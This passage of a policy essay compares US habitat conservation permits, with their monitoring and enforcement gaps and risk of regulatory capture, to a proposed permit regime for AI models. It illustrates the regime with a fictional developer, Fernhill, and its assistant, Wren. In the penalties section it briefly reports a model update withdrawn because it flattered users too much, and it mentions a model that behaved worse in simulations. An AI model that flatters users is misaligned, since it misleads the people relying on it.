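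This evidence does not show that the guarantee caused the problem. Some of the 43 plans were older than the guarantee, and a careless applicant might collect poor data and also forget to plan for changes. The agencies' policy contributed too, because it required adaptive management only where gaps in the data would otherwise pose a significant risk to the species. Still, the guarantee does create the incentive, and nothing in the guarantee offsets it.

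### The case for certainty

Landowners reply that nobody will volunteer for a plan, or invest in a project that depends on one, without knowing what it will cost. A developer commits land and money at the start, often with a loan, and earns its profit years later. If the agencies could ask for more at any time, neither the developer nor its bank could tell whether the project was worth starting. Senator Michael Crapo said when he opened Senate hearings on the plans in July 1999 that he wanted to assure landowners that the government would not reopen negotiations "each time a new issue arises".

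This argument is strong when the programme is voluntary and the ban is weakly enforced. A landowner who finds the permit too risky may clear the land without one, and the species then gets no mitigation. Even a plan with an overly generous guarantee could easily be better for the species.

Landowners need to know their costs in advance, but their habitat conservation plans can still allow some changes. *The Changing Face of HCPs*, a Fish and Wildlife Service article from 2000, argues that adaptive management can increase certainty if the parties agree on the alternatives beforehand. Under Montana's plan for native fish, for example, a 1°C rise in stream temperature triggers further mitigation. A company can still get a loan when it knows that it will pay $2 million if all goes well and at most $3 million if not.

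Dennis Murphy, a biologist who had worked on the San Bruno plan, told the senators that a new law should include both the guarantee and adaptive management. Murphy added that federal money would inevitably be needed when unforeseen events put a species at greater risk. This is a reasonable way to divide the costs, but it fails if the federal government doesn't provide the money.

### Pimm and Meffe's compromise

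The ecologists Stuart Pimm and Gary Meffe had proposed another solution in January 1998, in a letter to Senator John Chafee that more than a dozen scientists signed. Pimm presented its three recommendations at the 1999 hearings:

- The stronger the science behind a plan, the longer the guarantee should last. This matters most for plans that cover all or most of a species' range.
- The guarantee should encourage applicants to identify what might go wrong and to say how they would respond.
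- The greater the potential benefit to the species, the longer and broader the guarantee should be.

Pimm thought that many good plans might be better than a few superb ones, and compared protecting a species in many places to spreading money across many investments.

The compromise counters the incentive that Wilhere described. Under No Surprises, an applicant that studies a species carefully and lists ten possible problems takes on ten possible costs. Under Pimm and Meffe's proposal, it would also get a longer guarantee. Whether that would be enough to offset the costs depends on how much the extra years are worth to the applicant.

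The first and third recommendations can conflict, since a plan may have a large expected benefit but very little evidence behind it. It would be safer to base the maximum length on the science and use the expected benefit only to choose a length below that. Applicants also usually insist on a guarantee for the whole permit. A former manager of San Diego's monitoring programme told Camacho and colleagues that this insistence and political pressure make it hard to negotiate anything less.

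The rules nevertheless include part of this idea. When the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service decides how long a permit should last, it must now consider uncertainty about the harm, the mitigation and outside events. A shorter permit means a shorter guarantee, and renewal is a new decision based on the law and evidence at that time.

A refundable bond would give the holder a more direct reason to do research, because ignorance would cost it money. Camacho and colleagues describe a proposal in which the applicant posts enough money to cover the worst case and gets portions back as it shows that the damage is smaller. The holder would also have a reason to produce studies that understate the damage, so an independent party would have to check them.

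### How long an AI permit could last

AI models change much faster than forests. A new version can behave worse than the one before it, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. A developer can also give an existing model access to other software, such as email or a payment system, and customers find new uses without asking anyone. If the 3% chance of an uncovered change applied to each month instead of each year, a two-year AI permit would have about a 52% chance of at least one such change, the same as a 24-year wildlife permit.

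AI developers also have less need for a long guarantee. They can often change a model's safeguards within days, whereas a builder cannot move a finished housing estate to protect butterfly habitat. And if the law banned deployment without a permit, the agency would not need generous terms to persuade developers to apply.

Developers need some certainty because training a frontier model is expensive and customers build products on it. A sensible maximum length for the guarantee might be how long the developer expects to take to earn back most of the training cost, perhaps one or two years. Fernhill, the fictional developer of the assistant Wren, asked for two years, which seems reasonable as a maximum.

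The agency could follow Pimm and Meffe and set a guarantee of a different length for each declared harm. If Fernhill had tested Wren's medical advice in a large randomised experiment, it might get the full two years for that harm. Its fraud estimate depends on guesses about what criminals will do, so the guarantee for fraud might last only six months. Fernhill could earn an extension by collecting better evidence.

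Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations if they described the risks and how they would reduce them. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. That could work if officials decided each renewal on new evidence. If they renewed waivers automatically, a company could still be relying in 2036 on a risk assessment from 2026.

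### What should reopen an AI permit

Fernhill promised to apply again before making any change that it expected to raise a declared harm by more than 10%. This sounds responsible, but it has the flaw that Wilhere identified. If Fernhill adds a payment tool to Wren without testing how swindlers might use it, the company can honestly say that it does not expect any increase. The permit should instead depend on events that an outsider can observe:

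| Event | Effect on the permit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill replaces Wren with a more capable model | Fernhill applies again | Fernhill |
| Fernhill gives Wren a new type of tool | Fernhill applies again for the harms the tool could affect | Fernhill |
| A harm exceeds its allowance | The restrictions in the permit take effect, and the agency reviews the estimate | Fernhill |
| Criminals find a way around the screening | Fernhill improves the screening | Fernhill, up to a yearly limit set in the permit |
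| Somebody discovers a serious harm that nobody declared | The agency may restrict or suspend the model at once | Fernhill |
| A new administration dislikes the permit | None until the term ends | Nobody |

The first two events are Fernhill's own decisions, so they hardly count as surprises. Similarly, under the wildlife rules, a company that wants to amend its permit needs a new decision on the part it wants to change.

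A limited guarantee makes most sense in the fourth row. Criminals will certainly adapt, but nobody knows how much responding will cost. With a limit of, say, $10 million a year, Fernhill could budget for the worst case. If that was not enough to keep fraud within the allowance, the agency should restrict the release rather than make taxpayers pay for Fernhill's safeguards.

The rule in the last row protects Fernhill if the agency changes its mind without new facts. No Surprises also protects permit holders when there are new facts, which is much harder to justify if those facts show that people are getting hurt. An AI agency could promise not to reopen a permit early unless it published new evidence of harm. Developers would then be fairly safe from political whims, and the public would not have to wait two years for the agency to act on that evidence.

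A rise in harm is not always the permit holder's fault. The 1986 plan for the Coachella Valley fringe-toed lizard required annual counts of the lizards but did not track the causes of changes in their numbers. When the population fell between 1988 and 1990, the agencies presumed that the conservation measures were inadequate. The cause turned out to be a two-year drought, and by 1992 the population had recovered to the highest level on record. Camacho and colleagues use the case to argue for monitoring the environment as well as the species. Fraud may similarly rise because of a recession or a rival's model, so the agency should compare the harm linked to Wren with the overall trend in fraud.

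Chance can also set off a trigger. Fernhill would have to restrict some features if fraud reached 75% of its allowance. Its proposed sample of 2,000 fraud reports would contain only about six Wren cases even at the full allowance, so the trigger would be five cases. If the true harm were only half the allowance, the sample would contain three cases on average, but it would still contain five or more in about 18% of years. The first response to a trigger should therefore be low-burden and reversible, such as a larger sample and a temporary limit on bulk messages. Only a confirmed excess should reopen the whole permit.

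### Liability shields for approved safety plans

In the past two years, American legislators have considered several "safe harbours" for AI, rules that shield a company from liability if it takes certain precautions. Some resemble the No Surprises guarantee, because a company that follows an approved or published plan does not have to pay for harm the plan failed to prevent. The victims then bear the cost, whereas No Surprises at least nominally assigns it to the government.

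California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models. The original version would have allowed a developer sued for personal injury or property damage to defend itself by showing that the model was certified at the time. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for certain very large harms if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois approach is riskier than No Surprises in one respect, because an agency must approve a habitat conservation plan, while a company could meet the Illinois publication requirement with weak reports.

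Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers published documentation of how the models work and where they fail. Developers would have to update the documentation within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. This avoids part of Wilhere's problem, because a developer that found a fault could keep its protection by disclosing it. But the developer would not have to fix the fault, and a patient could still be hurt even if the doctor had read the warning.

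Texas has gone further in rewarding companies that look for problems. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through testing, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This resembles the discount for the timber company that finds its own problems. But the Texas law mostly bans intentional misuse, so it has little effect on incidental harm.

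The value of a shield depends on whether victims could have sued successfully without it. Suppose Wren's medical advice puts 800 people in hospital in a year, twice the declared number, at an average loss of $25,000. If half of the additional 400 could prove their case, a complete shield would save Fernhill $5 million and cost those patients the same amount. Fraud victims would lose much less because they could rarely sue successfully even without the shield.

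If legislators want to offer permit holders a shield, they could limit the shield to the declared amount of harm and keep the compensation fund open to everyone. They could also borrow the RISE Act's deadline, so that a company that knew of an excess and did not report it within 30 days would lose the shield entirely. Fernhill would then have a good reason to find out about the 401st patient before a lawyer did, because it would be liable for harm above its allowance whether or not it had looked for that harm.

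## Monitoring and enforcement after approval

Fernhill, the fictional developer of the assistant Wren, will learn about a 401st hospital patient only if someone is counting. Wildlife permits leave most of the counting to the permit holder. Wildlife agencies now have a good counting method, at least for wind farms, but they have often failed to enforce the counting, keep the results or act on them.

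### Who checks what

The agencies are mainly responsible for compliance monitoring and the permit holder for effectiveness monitoring, so the holder measures its own harm. Camacho points out that the agencies chose this division, since neither the Act nor the regulations specify who must monitor.

Even the government's monitoring starts with the permit holder's own report. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Monitoring and Adaptive Management*, a chapter of the agencies' handbook, suggests that the report cover the work done under the permit, the take of each species, the results of the mitigation, the money spent and any breaches. Agency staff read the report, visit the site or check aerial photographs if needed, and should write a yearly memo on whether the holder is complying. The chapter also recommends regular site visits and periodic independent audits, especially for large plans.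 A plan for a single house may need only one check that the owner has paid a fee.

It is practical for a wind company to do its own monitoring because it controls the site and has people there every week, and it seems fair that the company should pay. But the company must then produce evidence that could cost it money, and Camacho thinks the temptation to hide bad news is very strong. The agencies need to get the monitoring right before they approve the plan, because the No Surprises guarantee stops them from demanding a more expensive programme later.

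### From carcasses to deaths

*Estimating wind-turbine caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* explains that a searcher can miss a dead bat because it fell outside the search area, a scavenger took it, or it was hard to see. Searchers therefore usually find fewer carcasses than there were deaths. If each carcass has a chance g of being found and searchers find X, the simplest estimate of the number of deaths is X/g. For example, if they find four carcasses and g is 25%, the estimate is 16 deaths.

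Finding four carcasses is reasonably consistent with anywhere from 7 to 33 bat deaths. If only seven bats had died, searchers would still find four or more about 7% of the time. If 33 had died, they would find four or fewer about 6% of the time.

Dalthorp, Huso and Dail (2017), in *Evidence of Absence (EoA) Software and User's Guide*, describe the software that wind companies use to allow for this uncertainty, even when searchers find no carcasses. Regulators can then compare a cautious estimate with the permitted total. In Hawaii they use the number that the true total has about an 80% chance of not exceeding. Simple versions of the calculation give these results:

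| Chance of finding each carcass | Carcasses found | Simple estimate of deaths | Plausible range | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 7 to 33 | 25 |
| 75% | 12 | 16 | 13 to 21 | 18 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 5 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

The cautious estimate partly solves the problem that permit holders have little reason to look for harm, because better searching makes their allowance last longer, though it costs money. If two companies each killed 16 bats, the one that searched badly would use up 25 deaths from its allowance, and the one that searched well would use up 18. A company that searched badly would have to count five deaths even if it found no dead bats.

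The company tests how well its searches work. The Kawailoa wind farm on the Hawaiian island of Oahu has 30 turbines, and trained dogs search a circle around each one every week. Tetra Tech's *Kawailoa Wind Project Habitat Conservation Plan FY 2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the tests. Staff outside the search team put out 62 dead rats in place of bats, and the searchers found 95% of them. In separate trials, a rat carcass had a 74% chance of lasting until the next search. A dead bat inside the circle therefore has roughly a 70% chance of being found, and the overall chance is a little lower because some bats fall outside it.

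The dogs found no dead bats in the year to June 2025. If three bats had died and the overall chance of finding each one was 65%, the dogs would have missed all three only about 4% of the time. Their empty search is therefore much better evidence that few bats died than an empty search at a site where searchers find one carcass in five.

### A wind farm that exceeded its limit

Kawailoa's original permit allowed it to kill 60 Hawaiian hoary bats, an endangered species, over 20 years. The wind farm began operating in November 2012 and had reached the limit by 2017, according to estimates in the Hawaii Department of Land and Natural Resources' *Request for Approval of Amendments to the Incidental Take License* (2019). By March 2019 the cautious estimate of bat deaths was 87. The turbines had also killed Hawaiian petrels, protected seabirds that the permit did not cover.

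The original forecast was too low partly because the company had based it on recordings of bat calls made before construction, which predicted deaths poorly. After approving the plan, the agencies had also adopted the more cautious way of estimating deaths, so they were comparing an allowance set by one method with a total measured by another. To avoid this, an AI agency should specify in the permit how it will measure each harm and require the developer to use the same definition in its forecast.

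The company responded before anyone forced it to shut down. It repeatedly lengthened the season in which it slowed the turbines on calm nights, and in 2019 it installed ultrasonic bat deterrents on every turbine. It also asked for permission to kill 160 more bats, in stages, with more mitigation at each stage. The Fish and Wildlife Service amended the federal permit in September 2019, and the state amended its own in 2021.

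By June 2025 searchers had found 43 dead bats in total, and Tetra Tech's cautious estimate of deaths was 96, including an allowance for young that died because their mothers were killed. The estimate had reached 87 in the first six and a half years, then rose by only nine in a little over six years. The slower turbines and the ultrasound probably helped, but the comparison is rough because the model includes an agreed assumption about how much the death rate changed. The company now expects to stay below 115, the limit for the current stage.

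Another Hawaiian wind farm, Auwahi on Maui, had permission to kill 21 bats and had killed 46 when the state approved another 119, Environment Hawai‘i reported. In both cases, monitoring correctly showed that the permit holder was over its limit, but the main consequence was a higher limit.

That may have been the best outcome for the bats, because the companies had to do more to protect them and Hawaii kept its wind power. But if companies can expect an increase whenever they exceed an allowance, the allowance hardly limits them, and they have little reason to avoid forecasting too low. An AI agency could still grant increases, as long as the developer paid the full penalty for the excess up to that point. If Fernhill caused 9,000 frauds in its first year with an allowance of 6,000, it would owe $150 million at the suggested penalty of $50,000 per fraud, even if the agency then raised the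 allowance to 9,000 for the second year.

### Plans without monitoring

Kawailoa's weekly searches are far better than the monitoring many permit holders have promised. Kareiva's team read 43 plans closely and found a clear programme for monitoring effectiveness in only 22. Only seven of the 43 (16%) had a programme good enough to show whether the plan was succeeding.

The team judged only what the documents contained, so some permit holders may have done more in the field than they had written down. But promises left out of a plan are hard to enforce. Kareiva also told the Senate in 1999 that some newer plans had excellent monitoring, such as one for the marbled murrelet, a seabird that nests in old forests.

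Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Camacho cites a database of 274 plans approved before 1999, compiled by the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife. Of these plans, 35% required no effectiveness monitoring, 56% mentioned it in general terms or with little description, and 9% described it in detail. Four-fifths had no specific criteria for deciding whether the mitigation was working. In 2005 a Seattle newspaper found that 27 of 92 large plans had no monitoring programme.

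These reviews mostly cover plans written before the agencies adopted their 2000 policy on monitoring, so newer plans may well be better. Many of the monitoring reports needed to check this are missing.

### Reports that nobody could find

The valley elderberry longhorn beetle lives in California's Central Valley, where its larvae develop inside the stems of elderberry shrubs. Developers who destroy the shrubs have to plant new ones elsewhere, move some of the old ones, and report on the results. In 2002 researchers searched the Fish and Wildlife Service's Sacramento office for these reports. They could work out how many reports were due for 60 of the sites, and only 36% of those reports were on file.

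The developers may have written the rest. A library in San Francisco was supposed to receive copies, and although its collection was haphazard, it held 24 reports from the same period, 15 of which were missing from the agency's files. The agency had either lost those reports or never received them, and in either case it had not followed up.

According to the surviving reports, moving mature shrubs often brought beetles to a new site, while beetles colonized few of the sites planted with seedlings. Yet developers had planted about ten seedlings for every mature shrub they moved. The rules required a minimum share of the plants to survive, and seedlings survived at least as well as mature shrubs, so a developer could meet the target with healthy plants and no beetles. Similarly, an AI developer could report that Wren refused 98% of the scam requests in a test while the number of victims went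 up.

The problem extended beyond beetles. In 2009 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service requires from other federal agencies whose projects may harm listed species. In 40 of 64 files, biologists could not account for all the required reports. These files did not concern habitat conservation plans, but the same agency was responsible for collecting the reports. Its staff said they had a heavy workload and often put new requests ahead of chasing old reports. This is understandable, because the agency will hear complaints from applicants kept waiting for an answer but not from companies that owe it reports.

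As late as 2021, the essential documents for habitat conservation plans had not been collected in one place. Carter, Malcom and Harl (2021), in *A Database of Habitat Conservation Plans and Related Documents*, had to assemble a collection by filing a freedom of information request and searching government websites. They obtained 6,290 documents on 601 plans, or about ten per plan. That average includes the plans themselves, so it is too low for most permits that run for decades to have a full set of annual reports in the database.

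When Harl and colleagues reviewed 629 plans in 2025, so many required documents were missing that they could not properly assess whether the monitoring was adequate. The monitoring may have been adequate and the animals may have done well, but after four decades the government cannot show how well the programme works. The missing records also help explain why so few studies have tried to measure its results.

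Defenders of Wildlife, where the lead author works, recommends a central database, better record-keeping and clear benchmarks. The group campaigns for stronger wildlife protection, but its requests here are modest. An AI agency could require every developer to submit its data in one standard format and publish the results on one website from the first day. This would be much cheaper than reconstructing the records 30 years later.

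### Too few people and an unused penalty

Camacho reports that one Fish and Wildlife Service official in Washington state was responsible, among other duties, for checking 11 plans covering nearly 2.2 million acres. If that official had spent every working day on site visits, they would have had about 20 days a year for each plan and would have had to cover about 10,000 acres a day.

Staffing has since worsened in many places. *Fish and Wildlife Service staff down by at least 18%* (Doyle, 2025) reports that the Service's workforce fell from 9,957 in April 2024 to 8,179 in May 2025, and that it had 530 fewer biologists. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for Implementation of the Endangered Species Act Since FY2017* (2026) reports a net loss of 1,538 employees between January 2025 and February 2026, a period that partly overlaps with Doyle's. It also reports that funding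 for the part of the Service that handles endangered species fell by about an eighth between 2017 and 2026, after inflation. Few of these employees worked on habitat conservation plans, but the same biologists often process new applications and check old permits, so monitoring is likely to suffer.

An agency that finds a breach can send a notice, suspend the permit or revoke it. In 2006 Camacho found no record of any revocation in a government database of more than 450 plans, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. Permit holders may have nearly always complied, or corrected their breaches after a warning. But an agency that rarely checks will also find few breaches, so the lack of revocations is weak evidence of good behaviour.

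An agency may keep a permit in force despite evidence of breaches. People may drive on beaches in Volusia County, Florida, where sea turtles nest, and the county had a permit for the harm that cars do to the turtles. Opponents presented evidence that the county had repeatedly violated the permit's terms, but in 2000 a federal court upheld the government's decision not to revoke it.

The Act's duty to revoke applies only once the agency has found that the holder is not complying, so an agency that does not investigate never has to revoke a permit. The regulations also leave room for judgement. Under the general rules for wildlife permits in the eCFR's *Permit revocation*, the government "may" revoke a permit if the holder willfully breaks the law or fails to correct a problem within 60 days of a suspension.

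Revoking a permit is also a weak threat to a developer that has already built its houses, as Kostyack argued about the Natomas plan. Under some agreements, revocation was the only penalty because the government had not reserved the right to seek damages.

### Counting harm from AI

A company that runs its model on its own servers can record every conversation, whereas a wind company cannot record every bat its turbines kill. The AI company can use automated systems to search those records for signs of harm at a scale people could not match, as Anthropic did after its models' break-ins.

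The method used with the dead rats would work here. Suppose an auditor secretly opens 200 accounts that imitate swindlers, and Fernhill's monitoring catches 120 of them, or 60%. If the monitoring also catches 3,000 accounts belonging to real swindlers, there are probably about 5,000 such accounts in total. Allowing for chance in the auditor's sample, the range is roughly 4,500 to 5,600. The main weakness is that the imitations may be easier to catch than real swindlers. If the monitoring catches only 30% of the real accounts, the true total is 10,000. The auditor should therefore copy the methods of recently caught swindlers and change them often.

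The agency could also hold developers to a cautious estimate of the harm, as Hawaii does. Fernhill planned to trace 2,000 of an assumed two million fraud reports a year. If it found six cases involving Wren, the simple estimate would be 6,000 victims, but the cautious one would be about 9,100. If it traced 20,000 reports and found 60 cases, the simple estimate would still be 6,000, but the cautious one would fall to about 6,700. At $5,000 per counted victim, the larger sample would save Fernhill more than $11 million a year. Tracing the additional 18,000 reports at $300 each would cost $5.4 million, so Fernhill would have reason to pay for better monitoring.

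Several other features of AI make the counting harder:

- Privacy: people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and some business customers pay for services that keep no records of their conversations. Software can count and summarise conversations without a person reading each one, as a system called Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, is designed to do. An outside auditor would still need to read some conversations to check that the software was right.
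- Harm outside the chat: Fernhill's records may show that Wren wrote a scam message, but not that a pensioner in Ohio paid $5,000 because of it. Only the victim, the bank or the police know that, so somebody has to match their reports with Fernhill's records.
- Shared responsibility: a dead bat under a turbine has an obvious cause. A swindler may use three models, a stolen list of phone numbers and a talent for lying, and the agency needs a rule for deciding how much of the harm to attribute to Wren.
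- Downloadable weights: the developer has no records of what people do with a model that they run on their own computers.

For downloadable models, the agency could try to measure harm in the population, for instance with a large survey. This works only for common harms. If 6,000 of about 270 million American adults were scammed with text written by a particular model, a survey of 50,000 adults would include about one of them, who would probably not know which model the scammer had used. An applicant that wanted to publish its weights would therefore have to accept a very cautious estimate of the harm, or the agency would have to approve the release without knowing how much harm it would cause.

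The division of labour in the wildlife programme also needs some changes. The developer has the records, so it has to do much of the measuring. But the agency should choose the auditor and bill the developer, and the auditor should choose which records to examine. If Fernhill chose the sample, it could comply with every reporting rule and still leave out the worst weeks.

### What developers disclose now

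AI developers do not have permits, but 16 companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on their commitment to protect their models' weights from theft. As with the Kareiva team's findings, a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not necessarily a lack of action, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security.

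The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment led by Stanford researchers, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed their questions between the two years, which may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed particularly little about how people used their models after release and what effects the models had, which is information a permit would depend on.

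Disclosure can also come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. Under SB 53, California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for publishing its release report late. The studies from 2025 do not show whether the law has improved disclosure.

Incident-reporting rules are also new, and they mainly cover disasters. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. Both laws define these incidents narrowly, for example as a catastrophe or an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Fernhill could cause 60,000 frauds a year, ten times its allowance, without having to report any under either law.

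Most public information about smaller harms comes from the news. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index. If ChatGPT harmed only one in 10,000 of the more than a million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, that alone would be more than 100 people a week. A regulator can use the database to learn what kinds of harm occur, but not how often, because nobody knows what share of the harm the press reports.

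Governments have some capacity to check developers' work, but little of it is for monitoring after approval. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, making it one of the largest government teams of its kind. They mostly do research and test models for severe dangers, and they depend on developers for access. The American equivalent began with much less. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, while Fernhill budgets $7.5 million a year to monitor one product.

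An agency that supervised AI permits would need inspectors who only checked existing permits, so that new applications could not take all their time. That need not be very expensive. If 20 models had permits and each needed four inspectors at $300,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $24 million a year. A yearly fee of $1.2 million per permit would cover it, which is small compared with the $45 million Fernhill expects to pay in compensation. The harder problem may be hiring people who understand the models, because developers pay far more than governments do.

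### Penalties for a model in wide use

Revoking the permit for a popular AI model would stop ongoing harm, whereas revoking the permit for a finished housing estate often would not. Withdrawing the model is also technically easy if it runs on the developer's servers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users too much.

People come to depend on a model, which makes it difficult to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. If Wren had 50 million users, including hospitals and small businesses, officials would hesitate to switch it off over a few thousand extra frauds, and Fernhill would know that.

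A smaller penalty can deter a company more than a larger one if the company thinks the agency is more likely to impose it. Suppose losing its permit would cost Fernhill $1 billion, but the company sees only a 1% chance that the agency would revoke it for a given breach. The expected cost is then $10 million. If the breach involves 3,000 extra victims and there is a 50% chance that the agency can prove it and collect $50,000 for each, the expected cost is $75 million.

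The penalties should also take effect without a new decision by a busy official, as far as possible. A permit for Wren might include these:

| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| A quarterly report is late | Fernhill accepts no new users until it arrives |
| The cautious estimate of a harm exceeds its allowance | Fernhill pays for each extra victim and restricts the features responsible |
| Fernhill switches off a promised safeguard | The features it protected go offline until the safeguard is back |
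| Fernhill hides or falsifies data | The agency refuses a permit for its next model, and prosecutors may bring charges |
| Fernhill repeatedly breaks the rules | Wren closes in stages, and users move to the last version that complied |

The rule in the first row would have made a big difference in the beetle programme, where a missing report apparently had no consequences and the agency often didn't notice. Under this rule, even an understaffed agency would get its reports, because the company would lose money while a report was late. The agency would still have to read them, so a statute could require it to publish a finding on compliance within, say, 60 days of each report, and let outsiders sue if it did not. That would prevent an agency from avoiding its duty to act by never deciding whether there was a breach.

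Automatic penalties can be unfair when the measurement is wrong. Fernhill might have to restrict a useful feature because of a few unlucky cases in a sample, and the cautious estimate makes such mistakes more likely. Fernhill should be able to appeal quickly and get its money back, with interest, if a larger sample shows it was within the allowance. If the harm was serious, the restriction could stay in place during the appeal, since Fernhill can restore a feature in an afternoon.

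The threat of closure is credible only with preparation. The permit could require Fernhill to keep an earlier approved version of Wren ready to run and to test switching to it once a year. It could also require large customers such as hospitals to have a plan for working without Wren. Officials could then switch users to a slightly worse version, which is a much easier decision than taking an assistant away from 50 million people.

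Enforcement after approval would not work for a model whose weights were already public. The agency could fine the developer, take money from its bond or refuse its next application, but copies of the model would keep running on other people's computers. The agency could prevent harm from such a release only before granting the permit.

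## Regulatory capture

The wildlife agencies have lost reports, seldom checked on permit holders, and raised the limit when a wind farm killed more bats than its permit allowed. They may have too few staff, or the cause may be regulatory capture, a regulator's steady tendency to serve the firms it regulates at the public's expense. An AI agency would need to know which problem it had, because hiring inspectors helps an understaffed agency but not a captured one.

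### What counts as capture

In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney predicted that the Commission would come to adopt the railroads' view and act as "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected.

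Daniel Carpenter, who also examined drug approval as a model for AI, and David Moss of Harvard Business School use a strict definition. Regulation must repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have brought this about deliberately. A claim of capture therefore needs three kinds of evidence:

1. An account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to show that it is wrong.
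2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a company had a motive or benefited is not enough to diagnose regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims Congress has written into law. For wildlife permits, those would include the survival limit and the duty to minimize harm. An AI statute with clear limits would therefore also make capture easier to detect.

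Carpenter and Moss call regulatory capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new one. Suppose the permit for Wren, an assistant made by the fictional company Fernhill, prevents 9,000 frauds a year, worth $45 million, and costs $19.5 million in safeguards and monitoring. If Fernhill persuades the agency to accept worse safeguards that cost the same but prevent only 6,000 frauds, the permit still produces a net benefit of $10.5 million. The capture is then weak, which is a reason to repair a permit system but not to abolish it. If the safeguards prevent only 3,000 frauds, the permit costs $4.5 million more than it saves, and the capture is strong.

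Older theories of capture were mostly about established firms using regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think firms now more often try to weaken the rules or their enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. A large AI developer might want both kinds of capture, with easy conditions for its own models and an application process that newcomers could not afford.

### Explanations that look the same

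Some famous cases of capture look doubtful on closer inspection. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, discuss the Federal Radio Commission, which refused in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters. The refusal protected existing stations from competition, but listeners and radio manufacturers also supported it. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, became a symbol of capture after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But some of its friendliness to industry came from voters and legislators, who had given it potentially incompatible aims. At the mine safety agency, political appointees affected enforcement beyond any influence mining companies had.

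An investigator could look for different evidence of each explanation:

| Explanation | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|
| Capture | Companies press for easier terms, and officials give way even when they have the time and evidence to refuse |
| Too few staff | Officials neglect all kinds of work, including applications that companies want approved, and do better when the agency hires more people |
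| Too little data | Officials become stricter when better evidence of harm arrives |
| Open political direction | Elected leaders announce the policy, and it changes when they leave office |

When applicants supply the numbers, a staff shortage can make an agency's mistakes nearly always favour them without the agency being captured. Suppose applicants understate the harm by 30% on average, and the agency has time to check and correct one plan in five. The estimates it approves will be 24% too low on average, even if every official is trying to protect the public. If the agency then hires enough people to check every plan, the bias should disappear. If the bias remains, capture becomes a more likely explanation.

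Political direction explains some of the wildlife agencies' most generous decisions. The government openly defended its 2026 rule on the meaning of "harm" as a way to reduce the burden on landowners. Several scholars cited by Camacho trace the developer-friendly rules of the 1990s to a decision by Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt to increase the use of permits. Industry may have influenced both decisions, but voters could see who made them. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation with voters' approval is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own.

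### The case against the wildlife programme

In *Can Regulation Evolve?* (*UCLA Law Review*, 2007), Camacho argues in detail against the programme and concludes that it largely produces "private, ill-considered agreements between agencies and developers" that evade the ban on take.

Opponents of the San Bruno development helped negotiate its plan, but the 1982 amendment required only that the public have a chance to comment on an application. The agencies left any further public involvement to the applicant, reasoning that the plan belongs to the applicant who submits it. An applicant can refuse a committee like San Bruno's, and if it agrees to one, it appoints the members. Camacho replies that the Act does not prevent the agencies from giving other people access to the early negotiations.

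The public therefore usually gets involved late. In a University of Michigan study that Camacho cites, applicants were at least moderately involved before the comment period in 91% of plans. In 51% of plans, no environmental group was involved to that degree before the comment period. Public participation led to significant changes in only three of 45 plans. In 2000 the agencies extended the usual comment period from 30 to 60 days, and to 90 days for the largest plans, but the public could still comment only after the main bargaining was over. Some people had to file freedom of information requests to see what the agency and the developer had negotiated.

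The applicant's consultants also supply most of the biological information, which the agencies' often overstretched scientists review. Of the 274 plans in Defenders of Wildlife's database, 14% had independent scientists on scientific or technical committees, and fewer than 8% had independent peer review at any stage.

One Fish and Wildlife Service official told the Michigan researchers that the agencies expected staff to keep the customer satisfied and regarded the applicant as the only customer. The remark is damaging, but it comes from one person, and it could describe either a captured agency or managers following Babbitt's instructions to get more plans approved.

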